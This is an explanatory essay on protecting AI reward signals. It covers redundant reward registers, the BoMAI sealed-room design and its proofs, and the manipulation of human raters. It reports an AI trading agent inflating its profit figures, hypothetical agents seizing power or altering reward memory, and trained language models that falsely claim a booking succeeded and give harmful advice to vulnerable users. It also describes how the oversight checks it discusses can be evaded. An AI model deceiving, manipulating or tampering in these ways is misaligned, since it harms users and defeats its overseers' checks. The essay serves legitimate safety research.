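Software engineers have tested this assumption. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. Redundancy works well for hardware that wears out, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it won't necessarily work as well for software. Its benefit there depends on how independent the failures caused by design faults are.

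Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million.

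The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results on about 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, the expected number of tests with more than one failure would have been about 126, with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption that failures were independent.

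For some pairs of programs, the overlap was much worse. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936. If their failures had been independent, the two would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million tests. But the Irvine program failed all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed. If a designer had combined these two with a program that never failed, two of the three would still have failed together on 323 tests, the same number that the Virginia program failed.

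When two programs failed the same test, a vote would not necessarily have given the wrong answer. Each test required 241 results, and Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any one of them was wrong. The two programs might have made different errors, and comparing their results could have revealed the disagreement.

The researchers found 45 faults, and in a preliminary analysis about half involved more than one program. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the corner of the angle can be either at one end or in the middle. The researchers did not blame the specification for these mistakes. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may catch unusual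 mistakes more readily than common ones.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it never works. They had studied one application, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can establish independence for systems that must almost never fail.

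Comparing programs can still be useful when there is a safe way to respond to disagreement. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if their results differ. The Airbus A310 also used two programs for some of its wing controls, and the system disconnected if they differed by more than a set amount for long enough. Backup procedures then allowed the aircraft to fly and land safely. Neither system had to determine which program was right. A training system could similarly discard any reward on which its registers disagree.

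Independent failures are harder to assume for registers than for the students' programs. The students had no reason to make their mistakes coincide, but an agent that learns from a median can get more reward by shifting two registers together than by shifting one, so training may favour failures that coincide.

Multiple graders may also become easier to build without becoming more independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, notes that language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and that people have begun to experiment with this. Versions written by the same model may well share its misunderstandings, much as the similarly instructed judges in Wong and colleagues' study lost accuracy together.

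Knight and Leveson recommend looking for common causes of failure and changing the design to remove them, as hardware engineers do, instead of relying on chance to make the copies different. Keeping the registers far apart in REALab would prevent one push from moving them all. The designer could also store the reward with its sign reversed in one register, C. Suppose the true reward is 1 and something pushes the offset blocks of all three registers by 20 in the same direction. A and B then read 21, while C goes from −1 to 19, which the learner interprets as −19. The resulting spread of 40 sets off the alarm.

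REALab also has registers that store a value in the position of a single block or in the direction a block faces, so the same push would affect each kind differently. These measures protect against a single cause that affects every register, but an agent that learns how each register works can still adjust them separately until they agree.

### What an independent check costs

Uesato and colleagues observe that methods for identifying tampered feedback either rely on resource-intensive checks or leave the agent with an incentive to tamper if the detector has any loophole. Comparing three registers takes few resources but has obvious loopholes. Kumar and colleagues describe a resource-intensive check in their example of an AI that runs most of a trading firm.

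The AI's goal is to increase the firm's net profit, and the firm owns many assets that are hard to sell or value. The AI finds subtle ways to change the program that calculates profit so that it overstates the result. The firm could discover this by regularly selling everything for cash. If its books showed $1 million in assets but it could sell them for only $10, its accounts would clearly be wrong. But selling everything is expensive, so the firm doesn't do it often enough and loses a great deal of value before it notices.

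A second accounting program would be cheaper, and it would catch a change that affected only the first. It would not help if both programs used the same inflated estimates of the assets' value, just as comparing three registers cannot reveal an error in a score they all depend on. A sale tests those estimates against what a buyer will pay. In the terms of the 2017 theorem, a sale resembles a report from a safe state, and one such report can be more useful than any number of copies that might share an error.

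The price of that report determines how often the firm can afford it. Suppose that selling all the assets and buying them back costs 2% of their value each time. If nothing else changed, this is what the checks alone would cost:

| How often the firm sells everything | Value lost in a year | Longest time before a check |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 65% | 1 week |
| Every month | 22% | 1 month |
| Once a year | 2% | 1 year |

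Checking a random sample is cheaper. Suppose the firm has 100 holdings of equal value, the AI has inflated the values of 10, and the firm sells and replaces 5 chosen at random each month. This costs about 0.1% of the firm's assets a month, or 1.2% a year. Each month's sample has a 42% chance of including at least one inflated holding. If the AI keeps 10 holdings inflated all year, the chance that none of the 12 samples includes one is about 0.2%.

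Sampling works less well if the AI has inflated the value of only one large holding, because each month's sale has a 5% chance of including it. The firm also has to keep the AI from controlling which holdings are sold or how their sale prices are recorded. Otherwise the AI, which does most of the firm's trading, could sell only the assets whose values it hadn't inflated.

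## A sealed room in which the episode ends when the door opens

The trading firm's AI could gain by influencing even the sales meant to check it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a box to remove this kind of gain in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019, cited by the REALab group as 2020). Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), has its reward settled before it can affect anything outside the box. Their design is probably the most precisely specified box anyone has proposed, with a room design, an algorithm and a theorem.

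The design addresses an extreme form of tampering. An agent much more capable than people might earn the most reward by taking over the world, removing anyone who could interfere and then setting its own reward to the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "unambitious" if it has no reason to seek such power.

### The room and the agent

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door, and a human operator sits inside. At each step, the agent displays a short text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first ends the episode, recording a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

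No information is supposed to leave the room while the door is closed, so the room encloses both the agent and its feedback mechanism, whereas SplitBench puts a barrier between them. The operator is there because some tasks, such as proposing a research plan, need a person to judge the result. A program could give the rewards for simpler tasks, since the operator is not there as a safeguard.

The agent considers a large collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards. Each has a prior weight, its probability before any evidence. After each step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. At the start of an episode, it picks the model with the highest weight and chooses the actions that model predicts will earn the most reward in that episode. The agent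 is myopic because it ignores later episodes, although it looks further ahead than REALab's one-step myopic agents.

In some episodes, a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions. The probability of this is

*p* = min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant, so the agent relies on the mentor most when it has most to learn. An agent that explored by itself might try something catastrophic just to find out whether it paid. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum over all episodes. If *p* were 1/*i* in episode *i*, for example, the mentor would take over about 7 times in the first 1,000 episodes and about 14 times in the first million. They also prove that in the limit the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Both results assume that the agent's collections of possible worlds and possible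 mentors include the true ones.

### Why outside power is useless to the agent

The argument for the box has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise the current episode's reward.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, which ends the episode.
3. By then, all the rewards for that episode are fixed.
4. Affecting the outside world therefore cannot help the agent to get what it is maximising.

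Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator gives 0.5 at each, for a total of 5. After the sixth step, the agent could lure the operator out to carry out a plan that would give it power over its future rewards. It would then have earned 6 × 0.5 = 3, with zeros for the last four steps. Suppose the plan would also guarantee a reward of 1 at every step of the next 100 episodes:

| | Operator stays | Operator leaves after step 6 |
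|---|---|---|
| This episode | 5 | 3 |
| Next 100 episodes | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 505 | 1,003 |

An agent that valued all 101 episodes would choose the plan. BoMAI looks only at the first row, so it keeps the operator in the room.

The second premise requires the room to be sealed. If the agent could get a message out during the episode, someone might break in and enter higher rewards before the episode ended. Even with a perfect seal, the argument shows only that the agent is indifferent to the outside world, so it has no reason to avoid causing accidental harm there. The argument also does not rule out tampering inside the room, where the agent may be able to persuade the operator to give it high rewards.

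The zeros for unused steps can also distort the agent's answers. Cohen presented an early version of the design in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). In the comments, Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the agent correctly answers "yes", the operator leaves and the agent gets nothing for the remaining steps. With the figures above, "yes" at the first step would earn 0.5, while "no" could earn 5. One suggestion in the discussion was to let the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode, and Cohen agreed that entering it could also end the episode.

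### The memory-cell problem

Cohen and colleagues raise an objection to their own third premise. The rewards are supposed to be fixed when the door opens, but the computer stores them in memory, which can be changed. The agent might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory cell holding a reward.

Whether the agent would try this depends on which world-model it uses. The reward is the number the operator enters (the true feedback) in one model, and the number that ends up in the computer's memory (the observed feedback) in another. As long as nobody has altered the memory, the two numbers are always the same, so both models predict every reward equally well and the agent cannot tell from its experience which one is right.

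The two models lead to different actions, however. If the reward is what the operator enters, luring the operator out after step six earns 3 instead of 5. If the reward is what the memory finally contains, a process that changes all ten stored values to 1 earns 10. An agent using the second model would therefore try to get the operator to leave. Cohen and colleagues conclude that even a correct diagram of what can causally affect the reward does not guarantee good behaviour, because the agent acts on its own model of the world.

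### A penalty on memory

They solve this by giving the second model a much lower prior weight. They represent each world-model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Each machine has two working tapes, one with ℓ cells and one of unlimited length. During an episode, it can use only the ℓ-cell tape as working memory. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape but cannot output rewards.

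If the reward is what the operator enters, the machine only has to keep track of the room during an episode. It can treat the outside world as frozen and work out afterwards what happened there. But suppose the reward is the final content of the computer's memory. To output the reward for step six, the machine then has to predict during the episode what the operator will do after leaving and how that will change the memory, which should take more cells.

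The prior weight of a world-model is proportional to

β^ℓ, where 0 < β < 1.

Each extra cell a model needs multiplies its weight by β. Suppose one model needs 1,000 cells, another needs 1,020, and they would otherwise have the same weight. With β = 0.5, the second starts with 0.5²⁰ of the first's weight, or about one millionth. Since the two models predict the evidence equally well, this ratio never changes.

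The follow-up paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, also counts the information a machine can hold in its internal state. Doubling the number of possible states has the same effect as adding a cell, so a machine with *S* states has

Space = ℓ + log₂ *S*.

A machine with 1,000 cells and 1,024 states, for example, has a space of 1,010. This version penalises the total space and also adjusts for the number of machines with the same number of states.

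A severe penalty can slow the agent's learning. Suppose a crude model needs 50 fewer cells than an accurate one, and each episode's evidence favours the accurate model by a factor of ten. With β = 0.5, the crude model starts about 10¹⁵ times ahead, and the accurate one overtakes it after 16 episodes. With β = 0.01, it starts 10¹⁰⁰ times ahead, which takes about 100 episodes to overcome.

### The assumption and the theorem

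To prove that the penalty works, Cohen and colleagues need two definitions:

- A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts match some real quantity that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The number the operator enters is such a quantity, but the final content of the computer's memory is not.
- A world-model is ε-accurate on-policy after episode *i* if its probability for any future event differs from the true probability by at most ε, given how the agent actually behaves.

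Let μ be a perfectly accurate world-model. The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for small enough ε, every non-benign model ν that is ε-accurate on-policy satisfies

Space(ν) > Space(μ)

with probability 1. In words, a model that links the reward to the outside world and still predicts very accurately needs more memory during an episode than the truth does.

If ν̂(*i*) is the model that the agent uses in episode *i*, the Eventual Benignity theorem states that

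lim(β→0) P(∃ *i*₀ ∀ *i* > *i*₀: ν̂(*i*) is benign) = 1.

As β approaches zero, in other words, the probability approaches 1 that after some episode *i*₀ the agent uses only benign models.

The proof is by contradiction. An earlier result of Hutter's shows that the agent's chosen model eventually becomes ε-accurate. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if β is small enough, the chosen model will probably end up using no more space than μ. Suppose the agent still chose a non-benign model after both had happened. By the Space Requirements Assumption, this accurate, non-benign model would use more space than μ, which contradicts the bound on its space.

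The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. An agent using a benign model has no reason to arrange this, but the proof doesn't cover a computer that someone else has altered.

### What "eventually" and "probably" concede

The theorem gives no upper bound on *i*₀, and before that episode the agent may use a model in which outside power is worth having. If *i*₀ were 10,000 and each earlier episode had a one in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of reaching *i*₀ safely would be about 37%. When a commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked for a concrete bound, Cohen replied that he had not yet thought it through very carefully. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who also commented, thought that safety in the limit was easier to achieve than the post made it sound, assuming nothing goes irreversibly wrong before then.

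Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the early episodes. The agent should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. The agent never observes the outside world directly, so they expect it to learn about the door long before it knows enough to form elaborate plans outside. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't rule out an agent that has learned about the door and still believes that altered memory would count as reward.

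"Probably" is needed because any actual agent has a fixed β above zero. The proof for the 2019 version shows roughly how small β must be. Let *f* be the share of prior weight that the true model's machine would have without the memory penalty. The chance that the agent keeps returning to models that need more space than the truth is below 1 in *c* if

*f* × (1 − β)/β > *c*.

If *f* were one in a million, getting this chance below 1% would require a β of about one in 100 million. The designers would not know *f*, since they would need to know the true model of the world to work it out. They could choose an extremely small β to be safe, but the agent might then take much longer to learn anything useful.

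### Building the room

Cohen and colleagues also propose a design for the room, which they call elaborate but affordable for a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass box and another between the concrete boxes. The outer concrete box has a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot take the machine apart. The operator enters text and rewards by blocking laser beams that pass through the glass.

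Sensors monitor the pressure in both vacuums. If it rises in either, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. Blocking one of the lasers has the same effect as pressing the door button, which ends the episode, disarms the explosives, fills the vacuums with air and unlocks the doors. Cohen and colleagues think that the operator would be in much less danger than a coal miner or an astronaut.

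Their main worry is vibration. Unless the room is in orbit, at least one solid support must cross the vacuums, and the operator's movements could send a signal through it. They suggest cancelling most of the vibration and masking the rest with random noise, but don't work out the engineering. They also consider stranger routes, such as detecting the operator's position from the neutrinos their body blocks. A typical person blocks only one every few years, so this would be useless for sending a message during an episode.

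The design breaks the rule that precautions should be simple and inert, because it uses explosives, sensors and active noise cancellation. A fault in any of them could kill the operator or open a channel to the outside. One commenter on the forum post did not trust a door with a kill switch to contain a superintelligent AI. Cohen replied that the setup was not safe if the commenter was right. The argument for the box depends entirely on the seal, and nobody has built the room to test it.

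### Evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. For each of ten tasks, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that performed better than the median. They measured the network's size by the width of its widest layer and the environment's size by how many numbers describe its state.

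Larger environments generally had wider networks. The pendulum task has three numbers in its state, and its network had a width of 8, while a two-legged walking task with 24 numbers had a network with a width of 400. But a harder version of the walking task, also with 24 numbers, had a network with a width of 1,600, so width didn't depend only on the number of state variables.

This is weak evidence for the assumption. Different programmers built the agents and had no particular reason to make their networks as small as possible. Several of the networks were trained to choose good actions, which doesn't require a complete model of the environment. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, as the outside world contains the room, but they found no existing data of this kind.

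### Other minds inside the world-models

In the most heavily rewarded comment on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai suggested that the simplest world-model that predicts the operator well might contain a simulated alien civilisation. The aliens could predict the operator accurately until the agent trusted the model, then gain influence over the real world by making predictions that lead the agent to manipulate the operator.

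At that time, BoMAI penalised slow world-models. Cohen argued that simulating aliens who run a prediction algorithm must be slower than running the algorithm directly. Dai replied that the program containing the aliens might still be shorter, because it would not have to spell out the algorithm they invent. Cohen thought there was perhaps a one in five chance that such models would dominate at some point, and conceded that this was very high.

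The published version penalises memory instead of time, and its definition of "non-benign" is broad enough to include models of this kind. It is less clear whether they need more memory than the true model. The penalty applies only to memory used during an episode, and simulated aliens might do much of their planning between episodes, when memory is unlimited. The Space Requirements Assumption rules these models out only if it holds for them too, and the evidence from OpenAI Gym has little bearing on whether it does.

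### Short tasks and impossible calculations

Nobody could run BoMAI as described. The agent has to consider every computable world-model to be sure of including the true one, which means simulating the entire world alongside countless alternatives. It also has to compare all possible plans. If it could display any of 1,000 messages at each of ten steps, there would be 10³⁰ sequences of messages, even before allowing for different replies. Cohen suggested that a practical version would search only some of these plans, but said researchers would have to check whether each shortcut made the agent unsafe. Cohen and colleagues compare their work to minimax, an idealised method of playing games that came long before practical systems such as AlphaZero.

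Even a practical version would be limited to tasks that someone can judge without leaving the room. A cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal but would have to reward the agent before testing the proposal in a laboratory, so the agent would learn to write proposals that sound convincing. Christiano considered this the main obstacle to competing with less restricted systems, since someone using BoMAI would get answers that look good and could quickly fall behind people with other AI advisers.

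Cohen replied that people could safely experiment with an agent that has no goals outside the room. The researcher could test the proposal, discover why it failed and return better able to judge the next one. This assumes that a bad answer cannot do serious harm. Dai worried that the operator might leave with a harmful but very persuasive idea and spread it, even though the agent had nothing to gain from that. Cohen thought such a disaster unlikely if the agent wasn't trying to cause it.

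Cohen and colleagues later proposed two variants meant to produce answers that are correct as well as convincing. In one, two agents in the room argue for opposite answers to a question while the operator judges. If the door opens before the debate ends, both lose, so neither can gain by sending the operator out to interfere on its behalf.

The other variant replaces the reward with a measure of how well the agent helps the operator predict events. At the end of an episode, the operator states a probability *q* that some event will happen. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of a score, which is log *q* if the event happens and log(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.8 scores about −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, while 0.5 scores −0.69 either way.

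The agent uses a record of earlier events and their outcomes to estimate what will happen, so nobody has to wait in the room to find out. Its method of prediction treats future entries in this record as independent of its own actions, so it has no reason to rig them. It would still need the sealed room, because otherwise it could improve its score by gaining power outside and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

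## Why human supervisors make isolation harder

BoMAI's sealed room cuts the agent off from the outside world, but the agent still talks with the operator who rates it. Cohen and colleagues write that having a human in the loop "is not a safety measure" but a way to widen the range of tasks. The operator is part of the feedback mechanism, and each task that needs a human judge exposes the operator to whatever the agent writes.

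Kumar and colleagues expect boxing to be harder outside REALab for a similar reason. An agent in their simulation can collect every apple without going near a register, but many useful agents have to talk to the people who rate them. They therefore treat REALab as a one-sided test. Designers should be extremely wary of using a method that fails there, but a method that succeeds may still fail with people.

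### The supervisor as part of the feedback mechanism

When a human supervisor gives the feedback, the feedback mechanism includes what she sees, believes, remembers and wants. In the corrupt feedback model, these are all part of the state *S′*, which the agent's action helps to create. To secure the feedback completely, a designer would have to prevent the agent from changing the supervisor in any way that affects her ratings.

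Isolating a human supervisor is feasible when the agent sorts scrap metal into bins. The supervisor can sit in another building and rate the work by what ends up in each bin, and this separation doesn't interfere with the sorting.

Suppose another agent advises the same supervisor on which of two loads of scrap to buy. She picks the better load half the time without advice and nine times in ten with good advice. The advice works only by changing what she believes, so a wall that kept the agent's messages from affecting her beliefs would bring her back to half. The designer can narrow the agent's influence on her but can't remove it without making the agent useless.

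Like the adviser, a personal assistant is a case of high entanglement, because its ordinary work gives it ways to influence its user. Kumar and colleagues point out that if it recommends things to read, some will be about politics and some of those will be polarising. Training can then reinforce whatever effect these recommendations have on the user's ratings, even though the assistant has done nothing unusual.

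They also suggest that an assistant might gain by persuading its user that the services it can most easily automate are the ones that matter most. It could also gain by teaching her to distrust sources that are likely to criticise it, which would weaken any later attempt to check its claims against those sources.

### Why a person is harder to protect than a register

If an agent in REALab drags a base block across the room, the designer can look up where the block used to be and put it back. Nobody has such a record of a person's preferences. The designer could ask the supervisor to write down her preferences in advance, but people also change their minds for good reasons, and every such change would look like damage if the designer compared it with the old list.

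A human supervisor receives honest information and manipulation through the same channel. A wall can block a robot's arm while a camera still shows the supervisor the result, because physical contact and video take different routes. But a useful fact and a persuasive falsehood can arrive in the same message, so filtering out the falsehood requires evaluating the message's content.

Suppose that a user wants to put all her savings into one company's shares. After talking to her assistant, she chooses a savings account instead and rates the conversation 9 out of 10. The table shows three ways this could have happened, and whether three simple tests would raise an objection:

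| What the assistant did | Has she changed her mind? | Does she regret the change? | Were any claims false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained the risks of both choices fairly | Objection | No objection | No objection |
| Invented a scandal at the company | Objection | No objection | Objection |
| Described the shares' real risks but left out the account's drawbacks | Objection | No objection | No objection |

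Comparing her wishes before and after the conversation flags all three assistants, including the honest one. Asking whether she regrets her decision flags none of them, since a user who believes in the scandal is glad she avoided the shares. Checking the claims catches the invented scandal, but it doesn't distinguish the fair account from the selective one. That requires knowing what the assistant left out, which may take as much knowledge of the subject as the assistant has.

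The fair account isn't tampering as Kumar and colleagues define it, because they compare the user's ratings with her *idealised* preferences, which can allow for facts she hasn't yet learned. But nobody can observe idealised preferences, so the definition doesn't help a designer tell which of the three conversations took place.

Researchers can measure an agent's influence on a group of people more easily than its influence on one person. They can randomly assign some people to talk to the agent and others to talk about something neutral, then compare the two groups' opinions. This gives the average effect of the conversations, but it doesn't show which individual ratings the agent changed or whether the changes were for the better.

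### Role-plays and early training studies

An early test of whether a person could keep an AI confined was a game in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI and another person played the gatekeeper, who decided whether to give it access to the outside world. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the gatekeepers stood to receive $10 if they refused, and Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five attempts.

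This is weak evidence about how often people would give in. With only five games, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The same man played the AI every time, the stake was small, and the gatekeepers knew that no real AI would get out. The games also tested whether people would release an AI, which is more drastic than what tampering usually requires. A supervisor who would never do that might still be persuaded to rate the AI's work an 8 instead of a 6.

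An agent could also threaten its supervisor. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might demand high rewards by threatening to cause damage outside the room, since it would have no reason to prevent such damage. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because the agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. If the operator did nothing, the agent couldn't carry out its threat. They add that the agent could probably make a more credible threat than worldwide catastrophe. Their argument relies on the operator staying calm enough to see that doing nothing would defeat the threat, and it doesn't cover an agent that learns something embarrassing about the operator.

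The role-plays involved no training, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if training rewarded it for their approval. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

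In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see its attempts to use the tool, and they tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

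Williams and colleagues then made most of the users harder to exploit. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background, such as signs that they depended heavily on the chatbot. It gave them harmful advice and treated everyone else properly. A random audit of 20 conversations would have had only a one in three chance of including any of these users.

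Not all of this is tampering in the strict sense. A user who likes agreement and rates it highly has reported her taste accurately, and the fault lies in using her taste as the reward. But if the model tells her about a ticket that doesn't exist and she gives it a good rating, that rating is based on false information from the model, and Kumar and colleagues would count it as corrupted feedback. The experiment also shows only what happens when users behave like the simulated ones. The researchers concede that one of their settings was unrealistic, though they think it plausible that a small minority of real users would reward harmful behaviour.

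*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a related result with human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training language models on people's judgements. The researchers used an imperfect reward to train models to answer questions and write programs. The models learned to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses and to persuade them even when the answers were wrong.

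### Persuasion experiments in 2026

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a current model can change a real person's mind, which neither of the studies above did. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

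The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The human persuaders achieved less, although the researchers chose some of them for their skill and offered most of the groups prizes of up to £1,000:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
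| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. Forty-three of them then trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their own past conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results. Among people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

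The effect extended to behaviour. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants also had almost no sense of when the AI or person they were talking to was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and their suspicion of lying was 0.05. In the savings example, the user who heard about an invented scandal would probably be no more suspicious than the one who heard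 the truth.

These experiments measured how well the models could persuade people, not whether they had an incentive to. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and no model learned from the participants' ratings. The participants were also paid volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger, and a supervisor judging work in her own field might be harder to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, which gives this some support. But a designer who relies on the supervisor's judgement as a barrier now has to explain why she would resist persuasion better than these participants did.

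### Limiting what the agent can say

One remedy is to allow the agent only a few answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would make an AI much slower to persuade a supervisor to let it out. One of three answers carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits of information. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments wrote 294 words per message on average. If each word were a free choice from 1,000 (an invented figure), one message could carry about 2,900 bits, the equivalent of about 1,850 restricted answers.

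The limit applies to each answer, so over 100 questions an agent could send up to 158 bits, enough for a coded message of about 20 characters. If the agent can state a probability to three figures, the limit rises to about 10 bits per answer, though the supervisor may need fewer follow-up questions.

Restricting the agent's answers does less to protect the feedback, because even a one-bit answer can earn a better rating. Suppose a user asks whether each of 100 business ideas will work, and 40 of them would. She rates each answer immediately, giving 9 for a welcome "yes" and 5 for a "no". An honest agent earns 40 × 9 + 60 × 5 = 660, while one that always answers "yes" earns 900 without needing an argument or a hidden message. The restriction also rules out most of the work that anyone would want a human to supervise, such as writing a research plan.

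A milder limit is to make the agent's messages shorter and slower. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, to match the debaters. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its lead over the coached debaters, but it was still as persuasive as an elite debater. The limit also made the conversations less useful, or at least less impressive, since participants' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100.

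Designers could also hide information about the supervisor from the agent, but it is unclear how much this would help. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. One group found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects and concluded that the number of facts mattered more. An agent that knows nothing about its supervisor may therefore be nearly as persuasive on average. Hiding personal details might still have helped in Williams and colleagues' experiment, where the model used them to find the 2% of users it could exploit, but an assistant without those details would give worse advice to everyone else.

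Resetting the agent between questions erases its memory of the conversation, which prevents some plans that need several steps. But the supervisor still remembers what the agent told her. Resets also don't undo training. If flattery raised ratings in earlier conversations, the updated model will start each new one with a tendency to flatter, even though it doesn't remember the earlier ones. Resets also prevent the agent from helping with projects that last several days.

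### Changing who rates and when

Several people could rate each piece of work, much as several registers can store one reward. But raters who all read the same persuasive answer are unlikely to make independent errors. Even if their errors were independent, adding raters would help little if each one were easy to persuade. If the 48% of opponents whom the AI won over is a rough estimate of the chance that it would mislead one rater, a majority of three raters would be wrong 47% of the time. If the chance for each rater were 10%, the majority would be wrong about 3% of the time.

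Separating the person who receives the advice from the person who rates it helps more. Suppose that 2% of people would reward harmful encouragement and the agent can recognise them. The encouragement gets a good rating every time if they rate their own conversations, but only 2% of the time if a stranger chosen at random afterwards rates them instead. However, the stranger has to read a private conversation and may not know enough about the user's life to tell whether the advice suited her. The transcript may also persuade the stranger that harmful advice was good.

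*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes a stricter check, in which people ask only questions that they could answer themselves given enough time. They then pick perhaps 1,000 of the AI's answers at random and test them exhaustively. The AI can't behave well only on the tested questions, because people choose them after it has answered. If all 1,000 answers were right, the supervisors could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all its answers were wrong. At one working day per answer, the check would take one person about four years.

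Cohen and colleagues suggest having the agent argue against its own earlier answers. After a convincing solution turns out to be faulty, a team of operators evaluates a new one, and in the next episode they ask the agent for the best argument that the new solution will fail. The operators then have a strong case for each side, but they still have to decide which is right.

Supervisors could also wait before giving their ratings. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A rating given after that long would have avoided most of the influence of that one conversation. But an assistant that talks to its user every day could renew its influence, and the researchers don't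 yet know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

Delaying the ratings also gives users time to learn the facts. The user who thought she had a plane ticket will find out at the airport that she doesn't. But if each round of training had to wait ten months for its ratings, a developer could complete only six rounds in five years. Delayed ratings also don't work in the sealed room, because the operator has to settle every reward before the door opens.

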